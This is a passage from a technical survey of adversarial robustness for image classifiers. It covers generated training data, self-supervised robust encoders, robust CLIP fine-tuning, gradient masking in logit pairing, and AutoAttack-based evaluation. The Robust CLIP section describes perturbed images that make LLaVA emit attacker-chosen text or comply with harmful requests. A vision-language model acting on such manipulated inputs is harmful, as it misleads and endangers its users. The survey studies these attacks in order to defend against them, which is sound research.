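On one A100 GPU, the DDPM that Ghosh's group used makes about 71 CIFAR-sized images per second. A million images take 3.9 hours, and 100 million take 16.2 days. Selecting only some of the images multiplies the generation time. For its sets of one million, Wang's group made five images for every one it kept.

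Adversarial training on the images takes more compute than generating them. Wang's 70-layer network took about 10 minutes per epoch on eight A100s, so 2,000 epochs come to roughly 2,650 GPU-hours. At the speed Wang's group reports for EDM, generating its 50 million images took about 440 GPU-hours. Others can also reuse the images, as Huang's group did with Wang's, whereas every new classifier needs its own training run.

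### Generating images near a border

Choosing the most useful images from a pool requires generating the whole pool first. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by changing the generator to produce more images near a border between classes.

They start with a DDPM already trained on CIFAR-10 and an ordinary classifier. They cluster the classifier's internal features as in latent clustering selection, but use the labelled images, because no generated pool exists yet. Then they train the DDPM a little further with a second term in its loss:

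$$L = L_{\text{DDPM}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[ d_2 - d_1 \right]$$

To compute this term, they add noise to a real image, run one denoising step with the DDPM, and pass the result through the classifier. Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances from the denoised image's features to the nearest and second-nearest cluster centres. The selection method ranks images by the same difference. Lowering it pushes the generator towards images that lie between two clusters.

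The original loss helps keep the images realistic, but too much of this extra training still made them hard to recognise and less varied, and robust accuracy fell. About 15 passes through the data worked well. As with selection, border images make up only 40% of the final set for CIFAR-10, and the unmodified generator supplies the rest.

| | Full set | Guided set |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 1 million | 200,000 |
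| Further training of the generator | – | 0.4 hours |
| Generation | 3.9 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Epochs of adversarial training | 400 | 100 |
| Total time | 61.0 hours | 15.7 hours |
| Robust accuracy under PGD | 61.8% | 60.2% |
| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 58.4% | 57.4% |

*CIFAR-10 on one A100 GPU, from Ghosh and colleagues.*

Guided generation cut the total time by about three quarters but lowered accuracy by roughly 1.5 points under PGD and 1 point under AutoAttack. Making fewer images saved only about 3 of the 45 hours, and nearly all the rest of the saving came from stopping after 100 epochs. The guided images did improve the short run, since training on the full set for 100 epochs reached only 55.9% under AutoAttack. However, the full run improved to 59.9% when its learning rate fell gradually instead of in steps, which puts the guided set 2.5 points behind.

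## Training robust features before labels are used

The methods described so far all train a classifier, so they need class information from the start, whether from people, a labelling model or a teacher. An image classifier consists of an encoder, which holds nearly all the weights and turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a linear layer, which turns the features into class scores. But if the encoder can learn robust features from unlabelled images, only the linear layer needs labels.

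### Contrastive learning

Self-supervised learning trains a network on a task whose answers come from the data itself. Early versions rotated each picture and trained the network to predict the angle. Contrastive learning instead makes two random views of each image by cropping it, flipping it and changing its colours. The encoder has to give similar features to two views of the same image and different features to views of different images. In SimCLR, a popular version, a small extra network called a projector first shortens the features to a list z. The loss for one view is

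$$-\log \frac{e^{s(z,\,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(z,\,z^+)/\tau} + \sum_{z^-} e^{s(z,\,z^-)/\tau}}$$

where s is the cosine similarity, z⁺ comes from the other view of the same image, each z⁻ comes from another image in the batch, and τ is a constant. This is the cross-entropy loss with every image as its own class. With τ = 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 to the matching view and 0.1 to two other images gives a loss of 0.34. If the first similarity also drops to 0.1, the loss is 1.10.

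After training, researchers discard the projector, freeze the encoder and train a linear layer on its features with labelled images (linear probing). Kim, Tack and Hwang (*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, 2020) found that SimCLR features gave 91.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.6% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255, the usual limit. SimCLR's random views differ in framing and colour but never in adversarial noise, so the encoder doesn't learn to ignore that noise.

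### Attacking an image's identity

Kim's group added the missing adversarial noise with robust contrastive learning (RoCL). PGD normally perturbs an image to raise the loss on its true class. RoCL instead uses PGD to raise the contrastive loss, which needs no labels. PGD then searches for a perturbation that makes one view of an image look more like other images than like the image's second view. RoCL trains the encoder, also without labels, to give the perturbed view the same features as both clean views.

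A ResNet-18 trained with RoCL, with an ordinary linear layer on top, reached 83.7% clean accuracy and 40.3% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Supervised adversarial training reached 81.6% clean and 44.5% robust accuracy. Training the linear layer on attacked images raised RoCL's robust accuracy to 47.7%.

*ProFeAT* (Addepalli, Dey and Babu, 2024) reports that RoCL falls from 39.5% under PGD to 23.4% under AutoAttack, while TRADES falls only from 49.4% to 47.6%. A gap this large suggests gradient masking, in which weaker attacks fail because the model's gradients are misleading. Kim's group had tried 100 steps of PGD and still measured 39.7%, so running the same attack for longer didn't expose the problem.

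This also casts doubt on the finding that RoCL resists unfamiliar attacks better than supervised training. Doubling the budget of an ℓ2 attack from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered RoCL's accuracy by less than 3 points and the supervised model's by 13. RoCL may be that stable, or the attack may have failed to find the adversarial examples.

*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) tested similar ideas. One variant perturbs both views, and another pairs a perturbed view with a clean one. The second variant uses the same convolutional weights for both views but separate batch normalisation, because normalising clean and perturbed images together made the features worse. The paper's method scored 39.1% under AutoAttack in the comparison by Addepalli and colleagues, much better than RoCL but 8.5 points below TRADES.

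### BYORL

Contrastive learning needs large batches because the other images in the batch serve as the counterexamples, and attacking every image in a large batch takes a lot of computation. *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime* (Gowal, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore starts from BYOL ("bootstrap your own latent"), which needs no counterexamples. BYOL uses two networks. The online network has an encoder, a projector and a small extra network called a predictor. The target network has only an encoder and a projector, and its weights are a slow-moving average of the online network's.

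Their robust version, BYORL, repeats these steps:

1. Make two random views, v and v′, of an unlabelled image.
2. Run v′ through the target network to get a target output z′.
3. Attack v with 40 steps of PGD, looking for the perturbation that makes the online network's output least similar to z′.
4. Update the online network so that its output for the attacked view becomes more similar to z′.
5. Do the same with v and v′ swapped.
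6. Move the target network's weights ξ slightly towards the online network's weights θ, by setting ξ to τξ + (1 − τ)θ. Here τ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 during training.

Writing $q_\theta$ for the online network's output, the loss for one pair of views is

$$2 - 2 \min_{\delta} \cos\big( q_\theta(v + \delta),\; z' \big)$$

It is 0 when the two outputs point in the same direction and 4 when they point in opposite directions.

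The loss would also be zero if both networks gave the same constant output for every input. In practice, the slowly updated target network helps prevent this collapse. When Gowal and colleagues also matched the online network's outputs for the clean and attacked views, which amounts to adding a consistency loss, the risk of collapse rose.

BYORL needs a stronger attack during training than supervised methods do. With five steps of PGD, the model had 85.3% clean accuracy but only 1.1% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy rose to 37.9% with ten steps and 43.4% with forty. The group attributes the need for more steps to gradient masking, which self-supervised training seems to encourage. Training took 19 hours on 32 TPU cores for the network used on CIFAR-10 alone, and three days for a wider one.

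### Adding the classifier afterwards

After the encoder is trained, its weights are frozen and a linear layer on top learns to predict the classes. That layer can be trained on clean or adversarial images.

| Encoder | Training of the linear layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| BYOL | Adversarial | 91.2% | 0.1% |
| BYORL | Ordinary | 93.2% | 77.1% |
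| BYORL | Adversarial | 93.0% | 77.6% |

*CIFAR-10 with all labels, under an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, from Gowal and colleagues.*

Nearly all the robustness comes from the encoder. Training the linear classification layer on attacked images raised BYORL's robust accuracy only from 50.9% to 52.8% under the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. This layer computes each class score as $w^\top h$, where h is the encoder's features and w is the layer's weights for that class. If an attack moves the features by Δ, the score moves by at most $\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|$, so even an ordinary layer is fairly stable when Δ is small. No choice of w helps when an attacker can move BYOL's features almost anywhere.

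The features also carry over to other classes. With an adversarially trained linear layer, BYORL features learned on CIFAR-10 gave 14.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 7.2% for features from a model trained with pseudo-labels. Both scores are far below those of models trained directly on CIFAR-100.

### Where pseudo-labels break down

Gowal's group then removed most of the CIFAR-10 labels, keeping as few as 1%, or 500. They compared BYORL with UAT-FT, the method closely related to robust self-training. UAT-FT's labelling classifier was trained only on the images that kept their labels.

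With fewer labels, UAT-FT's accuracy dropped sharply, while BYORL's fell much less. With the fewest labels, BYORL was up to twice as accurate as UAT-FT under attack. With 500 labels, it matched or beat UAT-FT with 5,000 to 10,000, and it gained little from more than 2,500. But with all the labels, UAT-FT was a few points better under the ℓ∞ attack.

Under the ℓ2 attack, BYORL scored 65.4% with 500 labels, compared with 69.2% for the best earlier model trained on all 50,000 labels. Neither model used outside images. Adding 500,000 web images raised BYORL's score to 75.5%. On ImageNet, it reached 45.4% robust accuracy at 4/255 with all labels, 41.6% with a tenth of them and 31.6% with a hundredth.

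The experiments used more than 500 labels in total. The group used another 1,024 labelled images to decide when to stop training the linear layer, although it says this layer hardly overfits. Carmon's group had picked the web images using a classifier trained on all of CIFAR-10's labels. The 65.4% result does not depend on images picked this way.

### Why one label is enough in theory

The collapse is compatible with the theorem of Uesato's group, in which one label and enough unlabelled inputs produce a robust classifier. Gowal and colleagues, however, say that the collapse calls the theorem into question.

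The theorem assumes so little noise that a single label gives almost perfect pseudo-labels, so the unlabelled inputs are needed only for robustness. In this setting, robust learning needs just one label, the same as ordinary learning.

On CIFAR-10, ordinary learning from scratch needs thousands of labeled images. In Uesato et al.'s label-error experiment, a classifier trained on 500 labeled images got nearly half of its pseudo-labels wrong. UAT-FT trains the final model to predict these pseudo-labels robustly, including the wrong ones.

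BYORL avoids this by using the unlabelled images earlier, to learn which images resemble each other. The labels are then needed only to name groups that mostly exist already. The principal-component method from Zhai's group uses its single label in much the same way.

The comparison may understate how well pseudo-labelling can work, because the labelling classifier learned nothing from the unlabelled images. A classifier built on ordinary self-supervised features would probably make far fewer mistakes with 500 labels, and pseudo-labelling might then do much better.

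### Distilling from a self-supervised teacher

Learning good features and learning to resist attacks at the same time is difficult. Decoupled adversarial contrastive learning (DeACL), from 2022, separates the two. It first trains an ordinary SimCLR network, then uses it as a frozen teacher for a robust student. Writing T and S for the features of the teacher and student, the loss is

$$-\cos\big(T(x), S(x)\big) - \beta \cos\big(S(x), S(x')\big)$$

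The first term makes the student imitate the teacher on clean images, and the second keeps the student stable. Al-Najjar's group used a similarly structured loss to distill from an ordinary classifier, but their loss compares logits and depends on a teacher trained with labels.

Addepalli's group noticed that DeACL does poorly with larger networks. They attribute this to a mismatch between the teacher's training aim and the student's. SimCLR trains the teacher to distinguish every image from every other, even two images of cats, and a student that copies the teacher's features exactly learns to do the same. Their method, ProFeAT, adds the teacher's frozen projector to both networks and averages two copies of the loss, one on the features and one on the projectors' outputs. The student can then match the teacher's projector outputs without having identical features. The student also trains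 on more heavily altered images than the teacher sees, which makes the attacks more varied.

In a simpler test on CIFAR-100, adding an untrained projector raised the student's clean accuracy from 50.7% to 57.5% and left its robust accuracy near 24%. The similarity between the student's and teacher's features fell from 0.78 to 0.18.

| Training of the encoder | Labels used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
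|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Yes | 85.5 / 51.6 | 59.9 / 25.7 |
| DeACL | No | 83.8 / 48.9 | 52.9 / 23.8 |
| ProFeAT | No | 87.6 / 52.0 | 61.1 / 26.8 |

*Clean / robust accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, in percent, from Addepalli and colleagues.*

ProFeAT slightly beats TRADES here, but this TRADES model isn't the strongest available. The comparison by Huang and colleagues includes a supervised model of the same architecture that reached 55.3% on CIFAR-10 without extra data. On the smaller ResNet-18, ProFeAT scored 47.0%, just behind TRADES at 47.6% and DeACL at 48.2%. All these models used every label to train the linear layer, so although the results show that the encoder can be trained without labels, they don't show that a few labels are enough for the whole model.

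### Making CLIP robust

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million captioned images so that a picture and its caption get similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "A photo of a cat" and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it works for any class with a name, without further training.

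Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo also use CLIP. They pass its image embedding to a language model, which describes the picture or answers questions about it. An attacker who can control the embedding can therefore control the answer. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA with 25 images for each of six target texts, including one urging the user to sell their stocks. With changes of at most 2/255, LLaVA produced the attacker's text all 150 times.

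An earlier defence, TeCoA, applies adversarial training to CLIP using the labels and class names of ImageNet. This distorts the embeddings of images of things that aren't ImageNet classes. Because TeCoA relies on cosine similarity, it also controls only the direction of an embedding, while vision-language models use the embedding's length too.

Schlarmann's group wanted a new encoder φ that meets two conditions. The embedding of a clean image has to stay near the one from the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}(x)$, because the language model has learned to read those. The embedding of any perturbed copy z has to stay near that of the clean image. Measuring every distance from the fixed point $\phi_{\text{org}}(x)$ covers both conditions in one loss, called FARE:

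$$L(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x) \right\|_2^2$$

For every allowed z, including the unaltered image x, φ(z) lies within √L of the original embedding of x, so no allowed perturbation can move the new embedding by more than 2√L. The target is frozen and differs from image to image, which rules out a constant output.

The rest of a vision-language model receives only the embedding, so if clean embeddings barely change, the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining anything else. For zero-shot classification, Schlarmann and colleagues proved that the cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most $2/\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|$ times the distance the embedding moves. For example, if an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1.

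FARE fine-tuned CLIP with two passes over ImageNet's images, ignoring their labels. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attacked | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 19.0 | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 67.0% | 20.5% |
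| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 24.0 | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 61.1% | 32.4% |

*Attacks at ε = 4/255, from Schlarmann and colleagues. The LLaVA columns average caption scores and question-answering accuracy over four datasets. The zero-shot columns average 13 datasets other than ImageNet.*

Training the encoder at 4/255 lowers LLaVA's score on clean images by about 15% and raises its score under attack from almost zero to 26.3, still well under half its clean score. The targeted attacks never succeeded against this encoder, even at 4/255. However, LLaVA's F1 score for detecting whether an object is in a picture fell from 84.5 to 76.3.

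TeCoA trains with ImageNet labels, which help most on the classes they cover. On ImageNet itself, its robust accuracy is 44.3%, against 33.3% for FARE, when both are trained at 4/255.

The group also tested images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. At 16/255, the attack raised harmful answers from 12 to 24 out of 40 with the original encoder, but only from 13 to 15 with FARE. They call this result preliminary, since a better attack might succeed more often.

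### What text still adds

In *Sim-CLIP*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) argue that squared distance is a poor guide to meaning when embeddings have many dimensions. Their method maximises the cosine similarity between the new encoder's own embeddings of the clean and perturbed images, applying a stop-gradient to each in turn to prevent collapse. The loss doesn't use the original encoder or fix the length of an embedding, so FARE's argument for swapping encoders doesn't apply. The paper describes the method as unsupervised, but its attack formula includes the true label.

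Hossain and Imteaj report that Sim-CLIP produces better captions than FARE under attack, scoring 90.3 against 83.5 with LLaVA on the COCO dataset at 4/255. FARE's own paper reports 40.9 for what should be the same encoder, model and budget, so the Sim-CLIP tests probably used a weaker attack. The two papers report nearly the same zero-shot accuracy for FARE. Averaged over six datasets at 4/255, zero-shot accuracy is 24.4% for Sim-CLIP and 24.0% for FARE.

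Adding text produced a clearer improvement. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) used a vision-language model to describe each ImageNet picture in about 50 words. It then added a second term to the FARE loss to keep the perturbed image's embedding closer to its own caption than to other captions. The attack used during training is designed to increase both terms.

| Fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
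|---|---|---|
| TeCoA (class labels) | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| FARE (no text) | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE with class labels | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| FARE with captions | 51.6% | 25.8% |

*Averages over 16 zero-shot datasets, under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, from Waseda and colleagues.*

The wording of the captions also affects robust accuracy. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered it to 24.3%, and shuffling the words lowered it to 24.0%. A class label like "dog" leaves out colour, shape and setting, and these details may be why captions help with unfamiliar classes.

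With the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, captions raised average clean accuracy from 54.5% to 57.2% but seemed to lower average robust accuracy from 25.5% to 24.7%. The drop comes from PCAM, a dataset with two classes of medical images. FARE scored 48.0% on it both with and without an attack, as a model that always gives the same answer would, while the caption model scored 60.7% on clean images and 28.4% under attack. Without PCAM, captions raise average robust accuracy from 23.5% to 24.3%.

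Language supervision therefore still seems to help, though less with the larger encoder. A model wrote the captions, but it had learned from text and images that people produced. CLIP also depends on human captions, so even FARE avoids labels only during fine-tuning.

### Frozen diffusion features

An encoder that is robust without adversarial training would avoid the computation that such training requires. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) claim that diffusion models trained without labels come close to this. They feed noisy copies of labelled images to a frozen diffusion model and train a small classifier on its activations, without attacks. With a single attention layer as the classifier, they report 46% to 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

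Some of their other results are warning signs. The model with 56% under AutoAttack scored only 39% under 20 steps of PGD, although AutoAttack is the stronger test. Versions with a linear layer scored 4% to 5% under AutoAttack.

The added noise is probably the cause. The classifier draws new noise every time it runs, so a perturbation tailored to one draw may fail on the next. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. When Huang and colleagues did this in 2026, the robust accuracy of one attention model fell from 46.0% to 17.3%.

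They also tested a linear layer on frozen diffusion features with the noise held fixed, which removes the randomness. It resisted very small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was far less robust than an adversarially trained one. Diffusion features have so far been more useful as an extra target during adversarial training, as in diffusion representation alignment, than as a replacement for it.

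## Testing the result by attack and by proof

Robust accuracy measured by attack is only an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack may break some of the images that survived the first one. This is a particular problem for methods that train a network to give similar outputs to similar inputs. The training may make the network stable, or it may only make adversarial examples hard for PGD to find. The second outcome, called gradient masking, led researchers to overestimate the robustness of one of the first defences to match logits.

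### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added one term to the adversarial training loss, the squared distance between the logits of an image and those of its perturbed copy. This term uses no label, though the rest of the loss does. They wanted a defence that worked on ImageNet, where earlier models misclassified about 99% of attacked images. Ordinary adversarial training, which took about six days on 53 GPUs, reached 3.9% robust accuracy at a budget of 16/255, and adding logit pairing raised this to 27.9%. Each attack took at most ten steps and aimed at one particular wrong class.

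As a control, Kannan and colleagues also paired randomly chosen unaltered images, which usually show different classes. With random noise added to the training images, this clean logit pairing reached 39.1% on SVHN, against 44.4% for adversarial training, although there is no obvious reason why pulling the logits of a cat towards those of a truck should help. Logit squeezing, which just penalises large logits, reached 86.4% on MNIST, against 93.2%. They called these results competitive with adversarial training. If the results had held up, both methods would have been ideal for unlabelled data, because neither penalty needs a label or an attack.

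Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model released with the code. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy a lot. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the attackers' chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said that their 27.9% came from different models, which they had not released.

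In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own models with all three penalties. They first attacked each model with PGD at its usual settings, then searched for better step sizes and restarted the attack from up to 10,000 random points per image.

| Training | MNIST, usual PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, usual PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
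|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, other losses on clean images only | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training, half the images perturbed | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| The same, with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Adversarial training, all images perturbed | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
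| The same, with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

*Robust accuracy on 1,000 test images at 76.5/255 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10, from Mosbach and colleagues.*

The two penalties on unaltered images gave almost no real robustness. Pairing an image with its perturbed copy did better, raising accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from zero to 10.7% for a model otherwise trained only on clean images. It added about 3 points when half of the training images were perturbed and nothing when all of them were. With only 1,000 test images, differences of a point or two mean little. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy of another released model fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

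TRADES also applies the label to the unaltered image and a penalty to the perturbed copy, and it has held up much better, so these tests don't refute consistency losses in general. One difference is the attack used in training. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the ImageNet version of logit pairing trained on perturbations aimed at one chosen wrong class, which are often not the worst available.

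### How matched or shrunken logits mislead an attack

A network can lower a penalty on logit distance by becoming more stable or by making all its logits smaller. In the running example, an attack changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 0), a squared distance of 2. If the network divides every logit by ten, the same attack changes them from (0.2, 0.1, 0) to (0.1, 0.2, 0), a squared distance of 0.02. The penalty is 99% lower, but the attack still changes the prediction from cat to dog.

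Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, showed that training always pushes in this direction. If all the logits share a scale γ, and d is the distance between two outputs before scaling, then

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 d^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma} = \gamma d^2$$

The derivative has the same sign as γ whenever the outputs differ, so this term always moves γ towards zero. The cross-entropy loss has the opposite effect, because reducing it requires the logits of different classes to differ. On CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing halved the variance of the logits, from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding logit squeezing to ordinary adversarial training gave slightly more than half the improvement that pairing gave, measured with ten-step PGD. Adding it to pairing made the results worse. Much of the benefit of pairing therefore seems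 to come from smaller logits and not from matching.

Dividing every logit by ten shouldn't stop PGD, which follows the sign of the gradient and ignores its size. An estimate by Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, helps explain where the masking comes from. If the network were linear near an image, the smallest change that turns class y into class j would be

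$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_1}$$

The estimate divides the true class's lead by the slope, which is how fast an attacker can reduce that lead. Scaling the logits changes both by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the estimate. To raise the estimate, the network has to reduce the slope proportionally more than the lead. But a penalty on clean or slightly noisy images acts only at those points, so the slope can be gentle there and steep a short distance away, in a direction that random noise rarely takes. An attack that starts where the slope is gentle then gets little guidance from the gradient.

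This account is unproven but plausible, and it fits the re-test results. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and saw many local maxima. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example. Engstrom and colleagues also saw a bumpier loss surface, on which PGD needed more steps but still succeeded.

### Proposed replacements for adversarial training

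Shafahi and colleagues asked whether logit squeezing and label smoothing could replace adversarial training. Adversarial training also shrinks logits, so they tried to get its benefits by shrinking the logits directly. This would take less computation than running PGD at every update.

They used both methods much more aggressively than usual. With ten classes, their strongest label smoothing set the target to only 0.145 for the true class and 0.095 for each of the others. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images was also essential. On MNIST, robust accuracy was about 11% with noise alone, 0% with squeezing alone, and 79% with both.

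On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one squeezed model scored 52.3% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with the 45.8% published for the 2017 adversarially trained network. It also classified 90.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with that network's 87.3%. But its robust accuracy fell from 72.1% under single-step FGSM to 40.9% under 1,000 steps of PGD. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the model is less robust than the adversarially trained one against such strong attacks. They still recommend it because it takes little computation to train and is accurate against attackers who can't see the network's parameters.

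Summers and Dinneen saw a similar pattern with label smoothing alone. Moving 1% of the target probability raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%, while accuracy under PGD rose only gradually. With much more smoothing, a model that had never trained on an adversarial example scored over 40% under ten steps of PGD. Its logits covered a range of about 1.2, versus 20 for an ordinary model. They could not explain why so little smoothing raised accuracy under FGSM so much, but a large gap in accuracy between a one-step attack and a longer one is a common symptom of masking.

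### AutoAttack

These mistakes had a common cause, which is that researchers chose the settings of the attack on their own defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack so that nobody has to choose any. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the model survives all of them:

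1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps. The first step is twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the program halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and continues from the best point found so far.
2. Auto-PGD on a different loss, run separately against each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
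3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, again for nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 random trial changes and keeps the useful ones. It never computes a gradient, so misleading gradients can't affect it.

The second attack deals with logits that are too large. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the probability of the true class approaches 1. For logits of (2, 1, 0), that probability falls short of 1 by 0.33. For (20, 10, 0), it falls short by 0.00005, and with still larger logits the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The network's decisions are the same in each case, but PGD has nothing to follow. The difference of logits ratio avoids this:

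$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For an image of a cat, with the cat logit listed first, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 0) both give −0.5. The value becomes positive once the model predicts another class. The targeted version has a slightly different denominator. One published CIFAR-10 network, whose gradients were almost all zero, had 79.7% accuracy under the first attack and 40.2% under the full set of attacks.

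Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. AutoAttack's four attacks fail on different models. One network scored 89% under the first attack and 0% under the second. Another lost no accuracy under FAB but fell to 20% under Square Attack.

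The 2017 adversarially trained network kept 44.0%. This is still above the 40.9% that the squeezed model managed against PGD alone.

### How the attack changes the value of unlabelled data

The choice of attack can also decide whether extra unlabelled images seem worthwhile.

| Model | 20-step attack | Attack on each wrong class | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no extra images | 57.1% | 52.6% | 53.1% |
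| UAT++, 34 layers, 200,000 extra | 62.2% | 53.4% | – |
| UAT++, 106 layers, 200,000 extra | 63.7% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 extra | 63.1% | – | 59.5% |

*CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, from Uesato and colleagues, Carmon and colleagues and Croce and Hein. The AutoAttack figure for TRADES uses a very slightly smaller budget, 0.031.*

With networks of equal depth, UAT++ leads TRADES by 5.07 points under the first attack but only 0.77 under the second. Judged by the second attack alone, the gain would hardly seem to justify collecting 200,000 web images.

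AutoAttack also separates the two best models, which were nearly level under the 20-step attack. Robust self-training scores 3.5 points higher than the deepest UAT++ network. The difference seems to come from attacks that target a particular class. When Croce and Hein changed their second attack to target each wrong class in turn, instead of accepting any wrong class, the UAT++ model lost 5.8 points and the self-trained model lost 1.1. An untargeted attack tends to move toward the wrong class that looks closest at the start, so it can miss another class that it could have reached.

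Uesato and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking when they tried a gradient-free attack, plotted the loss around images and measured how quickly their attacks converged. Yet their best model scored 7.6 points higher under the 20-step attack than under AutoAttack. They had also published its score under a stronger attack than the 20-step one, and AutoAttack lowered that score by only 0.3 points, compared with 3.0 for robust self-training.

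### A checking procedure

The cases so far suggest the following checks for a new method:

1. Strengthen PGD until the score stops falling, by varying the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts. On MNIST, larger and more numerous steps took logit squeezing from 70.6% to 39.0%, and restarts took it to 5.0%.
2. Change the loss that the attack maximises, and aim at each wrong class separately. One of the label-smoothed CIFAR-10 models of Shafahi and colleagues scored 53.9% when the attack used cross-entropy and 40.7% when it used differences between logits.
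3. Run an attack that doesn't use gradients. If it beats PGD, the gradients are misleading. If it doesn't, they may still be. A gradient-free attack called SPSA left logit squeezing at 54.1% on MNIST, far above the true figure.
4. Remove the limit on the perturbation and confirm that accuracy falls to zero. This catches only broken attacks. The squeezed CIFAR-10 model passed, and its loss looked smooth around eight test images, but it still lost 11 points to a longer attack.
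5. Run AutoAttack, then an attack designed for the particular defence. Croce and Hein themselves call AutoAttack a minimum. If the model uses random noise, average the gradient over many runs, as in the re-test of frozen diffusion features.
6. Train the baseline on the same network with as much computation as the new method.
7. Remove near-copies of test images from the extra data.
8. Report clean accuracy next to robust accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, adding logit pairing to adversarial training gained 0.2 points under attack and lost 4.2 on unaltered images.
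9. Test perturbations of a kind that the model did not train on.

The sixth check matters even for careful recent work. In CIFAR-10 experiments with a million generated images, Huang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 64.09% by matching a diffusion model's features. Training the baseline for 800 epochs instead of 400 raised it to 63.96%. Feature matching still looks worthwhile, because it adds little to the training time and improved clean accuracy by more, but its gain in robust accuracy over the longer-trained baseline was only 0.13 percentage points.

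### Attacks that the model did not train on

Nearly all the CIFAR-10 models in this field train against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, which change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. An ℓ2 limit instead applies to the overall length of the perturbation, and is typically 0.5 when colour values run from 0 to 1. Within that limit, an attacker can't change all 3,072 values by 8 levels, because that perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, but can change a single value by 127 levels, which the ℓ∞ limit doesn't allow.

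| Network | Generated images | ℓ∞, 8/255 (trained) | ℓ2, 0.5 (not trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.00% |
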